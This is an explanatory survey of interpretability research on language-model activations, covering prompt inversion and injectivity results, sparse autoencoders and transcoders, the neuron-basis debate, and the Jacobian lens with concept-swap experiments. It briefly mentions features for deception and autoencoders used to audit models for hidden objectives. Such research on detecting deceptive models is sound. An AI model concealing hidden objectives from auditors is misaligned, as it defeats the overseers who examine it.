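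In another case study, a network counted how often a given letter occurs in a string. For "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" the answer is 8. Partway through the first layer, the matching samples had the same letter but only roughly the same count. By the end of that layer, both matched exactly. One layer later, at the colon, the samples had the same count but different letters, so the network had mostly discarded the letter's identity, which it no longer needed.

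Huang and colleagues also tested InversionView on GPT-2, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and the model should identify the recipient as Mary. Other researchers had already worked out the roles of 26 attention heads in this task, and InversionView suggested a different role for only three of them. One of the three seemed to contain almost no information, but Huang and colleagues suggest that it may register that the sentence has this general form. The decoder was trained only on such sentences, so nearly all its samples had that form whether or not the vector specified it. Huang and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a few heads in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights.

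### Different prompts have different vectors

InversionView accepts near matches because exact ones are rare. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that normally only the original prompt exactly matches a language model's final vector. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output.

Under the theorem's conditions, any two different prompts produce, with probability one, different last-layer vectors at their last token. The theorem applies to transformers that read from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Every component must be real-analytic, a strict form of smoothness. The functions in today's large language models meet this condition, but the rectifier does not because it has a corner at zero. Training must start from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution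 and use a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

To see why, take two prompts and treat the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the network's weights. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. This function is not zero everywhere, because some weights give the two prompts different vectors, such as weights that make an attention head copy the first token at which the prompts differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same vector. Training keeps that probability at zero, because a training step can't map a region of weights that has volume into a set that has none. Since the number of possible prompts is finite, the result holds for all pairs at once.

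The theorem gives no minimum distance between the vectors, so Nikolaou and colleagues measured the distances. They ran 100,000 prompts through six language models and compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token vectors. No two were closer than 0.000001, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-weight model, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to each. They compared more than 343 billion pairs per model and again found no collisions.

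The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Von Strauss (2025) notes in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the argument that training preserves injectivity does not cover low-precision training or the clipping of weights or gradients. He found no collisions when he rounded the activations of Llama and Qwen models to 8 bits, but he found a small number at 4 bits.

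Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the vectors at every position in one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces it. The second vector depends only on the first two tokens, so once the first is known, SIPIT can find the second in the same way, and it repeats this for the rest of the prompt. For a prompt of 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million. Trying every possible 20-token prompt would take 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴.

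SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour. Ten of the prompts were random tokens, so its success doesn't depend on the text being plausible. Słowikowski and Majewski found SIPIT at least 27 times faster than their own method, because it tests a real token at every search step instead of only at the end.

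Recovering text is much easier with a vector for every position than with only one. Nikolaou and colleagues left recovery from the last vector alone to future work, although their theorem guarantees that this vector contains enough information to identify the text. In *Rep2Text* (2025), Zhao, He and colleagues trained a decoder to recover text from the last vector and got back about half the tokens of 16-token Wikipedia passages. With longer passages, they recovered less of the wording but still most of the meaning. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports recovering nearly verbatim text from all the activations, but only text similar to the original from a single one.

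### How much text one vector can hold

The size of an activation vector limits how much text any decoder could recover from it. A vector of 10,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, holds 160,000 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes log₂(128,000) bits, or about 17. The vector can therefore hold at most 160,000 / 17 ≈ 9,400 arbitrary tokens.

There are more possible prompts of 9,500 tokens than possible vectors, so some of these prompts must share a vector, however the network was trained. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which treats each activation as a real number with unlimited digits. Two sensible documents may still never share a vector, because ordinary text is far more predictable than arbitrary tokens and so needs fewer bits per token.

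Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a model can recover from one vector. They put a single adjustable vector in front of a text and, without changing the model's weights, used gradient descent to adjust the vector until the model could predict nearly every token from it and the preceding tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for up to 1,568 tokens from novels and up to 792 tokens of random words. The vector has 4,096 numbers, so the same arithmetic gives a limit of about 3,860 tokens, and the random words reached about a fifth of it. Whether a text would fit depended on how unpredictable it was to the model, rather than on its length.

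However, each of those vectors was an input made specifically for one text. They show how much text a model can recover from a vector, which may be far more than it stores in one while processing a prompt. Zhao and colleagues used vectors that a model produced while processing prompts, and recovered roughly eight of sixteen tokens. That figure also depends on how good their decoder was, so it is still uncertain how much extractable text a model normally stores.

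### What exact matching leaves out

For images, Bordes and colleagues treated a vector as encoding whatever its matching inputs share. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a prompt's vector normally has only one exact match, the prompt itself. Together, these ideas imply that the vector encodes everything about the prompt, including its commas and spelling mistakes.

Both premises are reasonable, but we learn very little from the conclusion. For every vector, exact matching returns the prompt that produced it, which the researcher usually already has. This holds even for a network with random weights, since the theorem applies before training begins. Such a network has learned nothing, so exact matching doesn't show how a network has interpreted its input. Two different images with matching activations can prove that later layers ignore some property, but exact matching can't prove this for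 text because only one prompt matches each vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails to find something about the prompt in the activations, the information is still there. That is fair, but it also makes a successful probe less impressive, since a powerful enough probe could in principle recover any property of the prompt.

Very close matches can be misleading, as an example from Huang and colleagues shows. They looked at the vector at the plus sign after their addition network had read 982. The closest samples began with numbers like 985 and 986, suggesting that the vector stored the first two digits. But the vectors for different inputs were never more than 0.0184 apart at that point, so every input matched under the usual tolerance of 0.1. When they replaced the vector with its average over many inputs, the network's answers hardly changed. The vector did encode the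 digits, but the looser tolerance gave a better picture of what the network was doing.

### Choosing the distance and the tolerance

Approximate matching is more informative, but the researcher has to choose a tolerance for how close a match must be. For 550 + 737, a tolerance below 0.009 suggests that the head's output encodes a 5 in the first number and a 7 in the second. A slightly larger tolerance suggests a 5 and a 7 in either order, and a much larger one suggests only that one of the numbers starts with 5. Even at the usual tolerance of 0.1, 570 + 691 counts as a match, so the result doesn't distinguish the 7 from a 6.

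Huang and colleagues reply that these readings agree and differ only in detail. This must be true for a single measure of distance, because a larger tolerance only adds inputs to the set, so anything common to the larger set is also common to the smaller one. But they chose each tolerance because it gave coherent concepts, which risks selecting a reading because it sounds plausible. Their tests on the network's errors and on swapped activations reduce that risk, though these tests are separate from the matching method.

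The choice of distance measure matters more, because it can change which inputs are neighbours. Suppose three prompts have the vectors A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (0, 1). In straight-line distance, C is closer to A than B is. But if the next layer multiplies the first number by 0.1 and the second by 10, B is then only 0.3 from A, while C is 10 away. A researcher who counted A and C as matching would miss the difference that most affects the rest of the network.

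In GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 numbers, Huang and colleagues found that straight-line distance with a tolerance of 0.1 often left few or no samples, so they switched to cosine distance, which ignores the vectors' lengths. In the examples they compared, straight-line distance with a tolerance of 0.4 led to the same interpretation as cosine distance, but this doesn't show that the two measures would usually agree.

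Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, argues that matching the target alone can't determine a single answer, so the original input should be part of the question. His method works backwards from a chosen feature through the computation that produced it, and for GPT-2 it estimates what the feature picked out at each token position. Because the method doesn't use matching, there is no tolerance to choose. But it needs the original prompt, and it doesn't show which other prompts would have left the network in the same state.

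The best justification for a tolerance is that the rest of the network treats the inputs within it alike. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) measured how a model's output changed as the activation vector moved gradually from one prompt's to another's. The output stayed nearly constant over large regions, then changed abruptly at their boundaries. Networks with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. One could therefore count two inputs as matching when their vectors lie in the same region. Unlike exact matching, this test would give different results for trained and untrained networks.

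The tolerance also doesn't have to be the same in every direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measures how far a vector can turn towards a chosen direction, without changing length, before a later layer's response passes a threshold. A researcher could use these angles to allow large differences in directions that barely affect the network and only small ones in directions it is sensitive to.

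The researcher still has to choose the threshold and the response to measure. Two prompts might produce the same next token but different answers fifty tokens later, when attention retrieves information from the earlier vector. If the researcher measures only the next token, the two prompts will count as matching, and the samples will suggest that the vector doesn't contain the information that later changes the answer.

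## Splitting an activation vector into features

One way to interpret an activation vector as a whole is to look through many inputs that match it and find what they have in common. Another is to split the vector into parts that each represent one property of the input, such as being written in French or mentioning a bridge. Researchers call these properties features, and nearly every method for finding them assumes that a feature is a direction in activation space.

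### Concepts as directions

A direction is a fixed pattern across the columns, such as a lot of column 3, half as much of column 5 and none of column 8. If smiling is a direction, adding some of that pattern to the vector for any face should add a smile, and adding more should make the smile broader.

Gabriel Goh explored this idea in *Decoding The Thought Vector*, a blog post that takes its title from Hinton's name for these vectors. Goh used a network that compresses a photograph of a face into a vector and then rebuilds the face from it. Averaging the vectors of a few smiling faces gives a "smile vector", and adding this to another face's vector makes the rebuilt face smile. Goh guessed that the whole vector is a sum of such directions:

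h ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction and each s is its strength, and almost all the strengths are zero for any one face. He compared this to labelling a photograph with a few tags from a long list. A standard algorithm found the directions from the vectors alone, and they stood for things like sunglasses, facial hair and the angle of the head.

Goh also split the vectors of a system that writes captions for photographs. One caption mentioned only computer equipment, although the picture also contained Lego figures. The vector split into a "keyboard" direction and a "skateboarder" direction, so it apparently encoded the figures too, though not quite correctly. Goh asked whether networks really store sums of directions like this or whether the sums are only a convenient approximation, and people still disagree about the answer.

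### Three features in two dimensions

Directions at right angles to each other are easy to tell apart, but a vector of 10,000 numbers has room for only 10,000 of them. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use more directions than this by letting them overlap.

The smallest example has three features, A, B and C, in a vector of two numbers. Their directions are 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, one multiplies the vector by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds the products.

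| Active features | Vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, B and C still get readings of −0.5, which a rectifier sets to zero because they are negative. When A and B are active, each partly cancels the other, so the rectifier leaves the right two features but at half their true strength. When all three are active, they cancel completely, and the vector is the same as if none were.

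Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. More dimensions make superposition much easier. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.01, compared with 0.5 here. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, their overlaps add an error of roughly √100 × 0.01 = 0.1 to each reading, which is tolerable. If 10,000 are active, the error is about 1, as large as the reading.

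### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows a real network's directions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns them from a large collection of activation vectors, while the network under study stays unchanged. For each vector h, it computes

s = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec s + b

ReLU is the rectifier. The list s contains the strength of every feature, and it is usually many times longer than h. W_enc has one row per feature for measuring its strength, b is roughly the average activation vector, and c shifts each reading down or up before the rectifier acts. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction, so ĥ is the vector rebuilt from the features. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

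‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild h from thousands of features at once, which would be no easier to read than h itself. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

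The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If a vector contains 3 units of one feature and λ is 0.4, the loss is (3 − s)² + 0.4s, which is lowest at s = 2.8. Many newer autoencoders therefore drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths, with k chosen in advance.

Training gives each feature a direction but no label. To label a feature, researchers run the network on a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is strongest, and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common. They can test the label by having another language model predict from it where the feature will be active in new text. The same procedure works for single neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024), from the research lab Transluce, presents descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On automated measures, these descriptions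 were about as good as a human expert's.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did the same for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the team held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to flattery, deception and security flaws in code. Researchers have since used autoencoders to audit models for hidden objectives.

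The list was incomplete, however. Claude could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them.

### What the features leave out

Templeton and colleagues reported that their features explained at least 65% of the variance among activation vectors, so up to 35% was missing. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, expressed this kind of loss as a reduction in training compute. He estimated that replacing the residual stream at a single layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually leaves the language model predicting text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute.

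Researchers often reported a more flattering number, based on comparing the autoencoder's version of the vector with deleting the vector altogether. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 2.0 normally, 12 with the vector deleted, and 2.5 with the autoencoder's version. The autoencoder has recovered 9.5 of the 10 points that deletion added to the loss, or 95 percent. But a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 can be as large as the increase from replacing a large model with a far smaller one.

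Leo Gao, who had trained large autoencoders at OpenAI, largely agreed with Bushnaq but said that how well people can explain the features should count too. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought the conversion to compute was hard to do accurately. He guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite their errors.

It also matters whether the network uses what a reconstruction misses. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests two ways to approximate the MLP, the part of each layer that works on each token position separately. The first is a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, using a few features at a time. The second keeps only the MLP's most active neurons and applies a learned linear correction to the result. The second method rebuilt the MLP's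 output less accurately but kept the language model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what the transcoders captured was evidently irrelevant to the model's behaviour, so a low reconstruction error is only a rough guide to whether a method has found what matters.

### Different runs find different features

If a network had a fixed list of features, two autoencoders trained on the same vectors should find the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of the features appeared in both runs. They concluded that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way but does not necessarily find the features the network really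 uses.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a smaller share of features recurs across runs when transcoders are larger. About 30 percent of features recurred in another run when there were 32,000, but only about 2 percent did when there were a million. This is evidence against the idea that the true list of features is much longer than 131,000 and each run finds a different part of it. If that were so, larger autoencoders should agree more, because each would cover more of the list. The number of recurring features did rise, from 9,800 to 22,000, so the larger transcoders found more stable features along with a great many unstable ones.

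About three quarters of the recurring features in the smallest transcoder each matched a single neuron in the original network, both in what activated them and in what they added to the output. For the largest transcoder, the share was about half.

### Features that form a circle

A single direction can only represent more or less of something, but some of what networks represent has a different structure. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, moving forward two days is a turn of two sevenths of the circle, or about 103 degrees. Their experiments suggested that the models use the circle to work out answers such as which day comes two days after Monday.

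An autoencoder can represent the circle with one feature for each day, or with several features that each cover an arc. The list of features then covers all the days, but a person reading the labels wouldn't learn that Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. That information is in the angles between the features' directions. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping autoencoder features whose directions were similar.

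This is a problem mainly for people who expect every thought to break down into a list of independent parts. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* similarly argues that weaker versions of the hypothesis are probably true and strong versions are probably false.

### Features of the activations or of the model

Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq raised a more basic objection in *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed* (2025). An autoencoder learns only from activation vectors, not from what later layers do with them. It therefore finds features that describe the vectors efficiently, which may differ from the features the network uses to compute.

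For example, suppose a network represents "red" and "square" in two directions at right angles, and later layers use them separately. Rebuilding the vector for a red square from these two features, each at strength 1, incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single "red square" feature pointing halfway between them would need a strength of only √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If red squares are common enough in the training data, the autoencoder will get a lower loss by learning the combined feature. Its label would make sense to people, even though no part of the network uses "red square" as a single feature.

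A sensible label is also weak evidence because sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparently meaningful activity because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The explanations of random networks probably seem plausible because text has so much structure that some of it survives in any network's activations. A researcher can check for this by training a second autoencoder on a random network and measuring how much better the one trained on the real network does.

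Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model, so it's hard to check the features an autoencoder finds. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a language model designed so that each MLP's output is a sum of a few known vectors. A transcoder's directions were closer to these vectors than a sparse autoencoder's, with an average cosine similarity 53 percent higher. This supports Chughtai and Bushnaq, because the transcoder learns from how the MLP turns its input into its output, whereas the autoencoder learns only from the output.

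Transcoders don't fully solve the problem either. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the original MLP respond to small changes in their input. The responses agreed mainly where the transcoder's features matched single neurons.

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, published negative results in March 2025 and gave the method a lower priority. The team had tried to detect harmful requests from a chatbot's activations, including kinds of request that weren't in the training data. A simple probe on the raw activations worked better than probes that used autoencoder features. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) similarly found that autoencoders did no better than standard probes across 113 classification tasks.

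The comparison favours probes in one respect, because it doesn't credit autoencoders for finding things that nobody had thought to look for. Training a probe takes labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. The team accepted that autoencoders could still be useful for such exploration. But for a known danger, such as a request for help with a weapon, there is little reason to prefer an autoencoder to a probe, which is more accurate and needs less computing.

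In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team announced a broader change. It had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and would instead choose specific safety problems, find tasks on which it could measure progress, and start with the simplest method that might work. Autoencoders remained one option.

### The dispute over single neurons

Autoencoders and transcoders became popular partly because a network's own neurons seemed unreadable. A language model's neurons are the units inside each layer's MLP, and their activations make up the temporary list that the layer produces for each token. A non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so neurons are not arbitrary in the way that the residual stream's columns are. But many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's 2023 paper mentions one in Inception v1, an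 early image recogniser, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Nick Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI and now works at the AI company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread such cases. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, reports his new explanation that the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. It also reports sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the argument was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much.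 Cammarata conceded that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in Inception v1 to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. When he retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general where a larger version had neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller versions should have packed unrelated things together for lack of room.

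Cammarata gives estimates for language models from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have large positive or large negative activations, so he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A job can be fairly broad. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He says the percentages depend on what one counts as a single thing and how far one looks into weak activations.

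### Why one study found 2 percent and another 90

An OpenAI project that Cammarata started had reached a much lower figure in 2023. GPT-4 wrote short explanations of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent.

The OpenAI project used a different test as well as an older model. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in a thousand, always in passages about the *Titanic*, and an activation of 1 on 30 percent of all tokens, for no obvious reason. An explanation that perfectly predicts the strong activations and nothing else would capture about 31 percent of the variance, because the weak activations are much more common. The neuron would fail the OpenAI test, but Cammarata would probably count it as having one main job. Better tools and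 newer models may well account for much of the change from 2 to 90 percent, but nobody can tell how much without applying the same test to both models.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's results fit this explanation. They tested how easily a judge could tell one unit's examples from other units' examples. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the full range.

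Much therefore depends on whether weak activations matter to the network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical follow-up to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When the team set the weakest 92.2 percent of the chosen experts' activations to zero for each token, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

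Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, a judge could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text 95 percent of the time. This test is easy when a neuron responds to a narrow subject, because random text rarely mentions that subject. In a harder test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. The researchers then deleted the neuron and substituted the predicted activations, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.

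inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's figure also leaves out an extra expert that processes every token. Counting it, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8 percent. None of this contradicts Cammarata's 90 percent, which inneratom-ai has yet to test. But 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, a person couldn't read that many for a single token.

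### What a neuron does to the output

Neurons may have seemed poor units of analysis partly because earlier comparisons with autoencoders often used the MLP's output, where the neurons' activations have already been mixed into the arbitrary columns of the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the activations before this mixing and needed about a hundredth as many units as with MLP outputs to account for Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs. With a better estimate of each unit's influence, about 200 neurons reproduced the choice almost perfectly. That is about as few as with autoencoder features, without the need to train an autoencoder.

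The inputs that activate a neuron can also be confusing even when its effect on the output is clear. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely, for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone looking only at the inputs would think the neuron had two unrelated functions, and its automatic description in Choi and colleagues' database doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled.

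Learned features still do better than neurons with very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. Features that match single neurons are also rare in early layers, so transcoders may add more there.

Every method that relies on examples has difficulty with rare cases. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate how models will behave in unfamiliar situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity well on ordinary text may fail in those situations. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare role related to tornadoes, which a researcher with fewer examples could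 easily have missed.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the residual stream may still need splitting. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Neurons could still help us read the stream they add to, since Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. But the stream also contains information that attention has brought in from earlier tokens, which a list of the neurons active at the current token would not explain.

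## Reading an activation vector as words the model may say

A sparse autoencoder's features have no labels until somebody studies them, but a language model already links vectors to words when it scores possible next tokens. It multiplies its last vector by each token's row in a table, W_U, just as a researcher multiplies a vector by a feature's direction to read the feature. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a researcher can also apply the table to a vector from a middle layer and see which words score highest.

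### The logit lens

A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced this method, the logit lens, in 2020. ("Logits" is the technical name for the scores.) For a vector h from any layer, the readout is

scores = W_U · norm(h)

where norm rescales the vector in the same way as the model does before scoring. The top word is the one the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15, the top tokens are generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

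The logit lens does badly in early layers because W_U fits the last layer's vectors, and an earlier layer may store the same concept in a different direction. Suppose the stream has two numbers, and W_U's row for "spider" is (1, 0) and its row for "eight" is (0, 1). If a middle layer stores "spider" in the second number and later layers swap the two numbers, then (0, 2) means "spider" at that layer, but the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0 and "eight" a score of 2. An earlier layer has more layers after it that can make such changes, and early readouts are often gibberish.

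Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tried to fix this by training a correction for each layer. Their tuned lens predicts the model's final output better than the logit lens does, but a lens can predict the output well without showing the steps that lead to it.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) presents a correction that needs no training. It measures what the later layers do to a small change in the vector and records this in a Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input rises slightly. In the example above, raising the second number by 0.01 raises the first number of the final vector by 0.01, and raising the first number raises the second by the same amount.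 The Jacobian J therefore has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying (0, 2) by J gives (2, 0), and W_U now scores "spider" 2 and "eight" 0.

Real layers are non-linear, so the Jacobian differs from one prompt to another. In a question about legs, strengthening "spider" may make "eight" more likely, but in most other text about spiders it won't. Gurnee and colleagues average over a thousand passages of 128 tokens, which should keep the general effect and wash out most of the effects peculiar to one context:

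J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

Here h_t is the vector at the chosen layer and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. The average covers every such pair of positions in every passage. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the researchers stop one layer short of the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.) Each layer gets one table J, which they calculate once and then use for any input:

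scores = W_U · norm(J h)

Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of the words that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later.

Reading an activation vector as words the model may say is different from predicting the next word. In most layers, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, matched the model's next-token predictions less well than the logit lens or the tuned lens. In the Gemma example, "spiders" enters the J-lens list at layer 21 and is at the top from layer 22 to 24, although "the animal that spins webs has spiders" would be a strange sentence. At layer 25, the words on the list change to "legs" and "claws".

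Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a question whose answer was "red" and whose unspoken middle step was Mars. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers but only fragments such as "valea" before that. The tuned lens ranked "red" first, ahead of "Mars", from 38 percent of the way through the model onwards.

Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's request, offers an explanation. A trained correction learns whatever usually accompanies a given state, including conclusions the model has not yet drawn. The Jacobian describes the effect of a change too small to trigger those inferences, so it stays closer to what the vector contains at that layer.

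### Reading an unspoken step and changing it

The word "spider" in a readout shows that the vector encodes something about spiders. To find out whether the model uses that information, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the middle layers' readouts, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer.

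The researchers then swapped "spider" for "ant". Each token has its own J-lens direction, given by its row of W_U J. They calculated how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions each vector contained and exchanged the two amounts, leaving the rest of the vector alone. A vector with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would end up with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". When they did this at every token position, the model's answer changed to 6.

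Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping in a random replacement from the same category made the predicted answer the model's top choice 54 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Another possible explanation is that the "spider" direction overlaps with the direction for "8". The swap would then change the answer directly, and the model need not have used "spider" as a step. To test this, the team also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which the two swaps worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the model, as one would expect if the model first works out the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

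Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much of a concept's influence lies in the part that the J-lens can read. For each intermediate concept in 90 questions, they found a direction without the lens by averaging vectors from prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They then split this direction into a readable part, made from 25 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The readable part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance.

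| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer came top |
|---|---|
| The two words' J-lens directions | 60% |
| The readable part of the separately found direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the readable part held at its original value | 6% |

The readable part therefore produced most of the effect despite being small. The drop from 28 to 6 percent suggests that the remainder worked mainly by causing later layers to restore the concept to readable form.

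Swaps also affected planning. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 ended its next line with "coming fight", and the J-lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of that line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned rhyme influenced how the model led up to it. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readouts of Opus 4.5 showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers, in the order the calculation requires.

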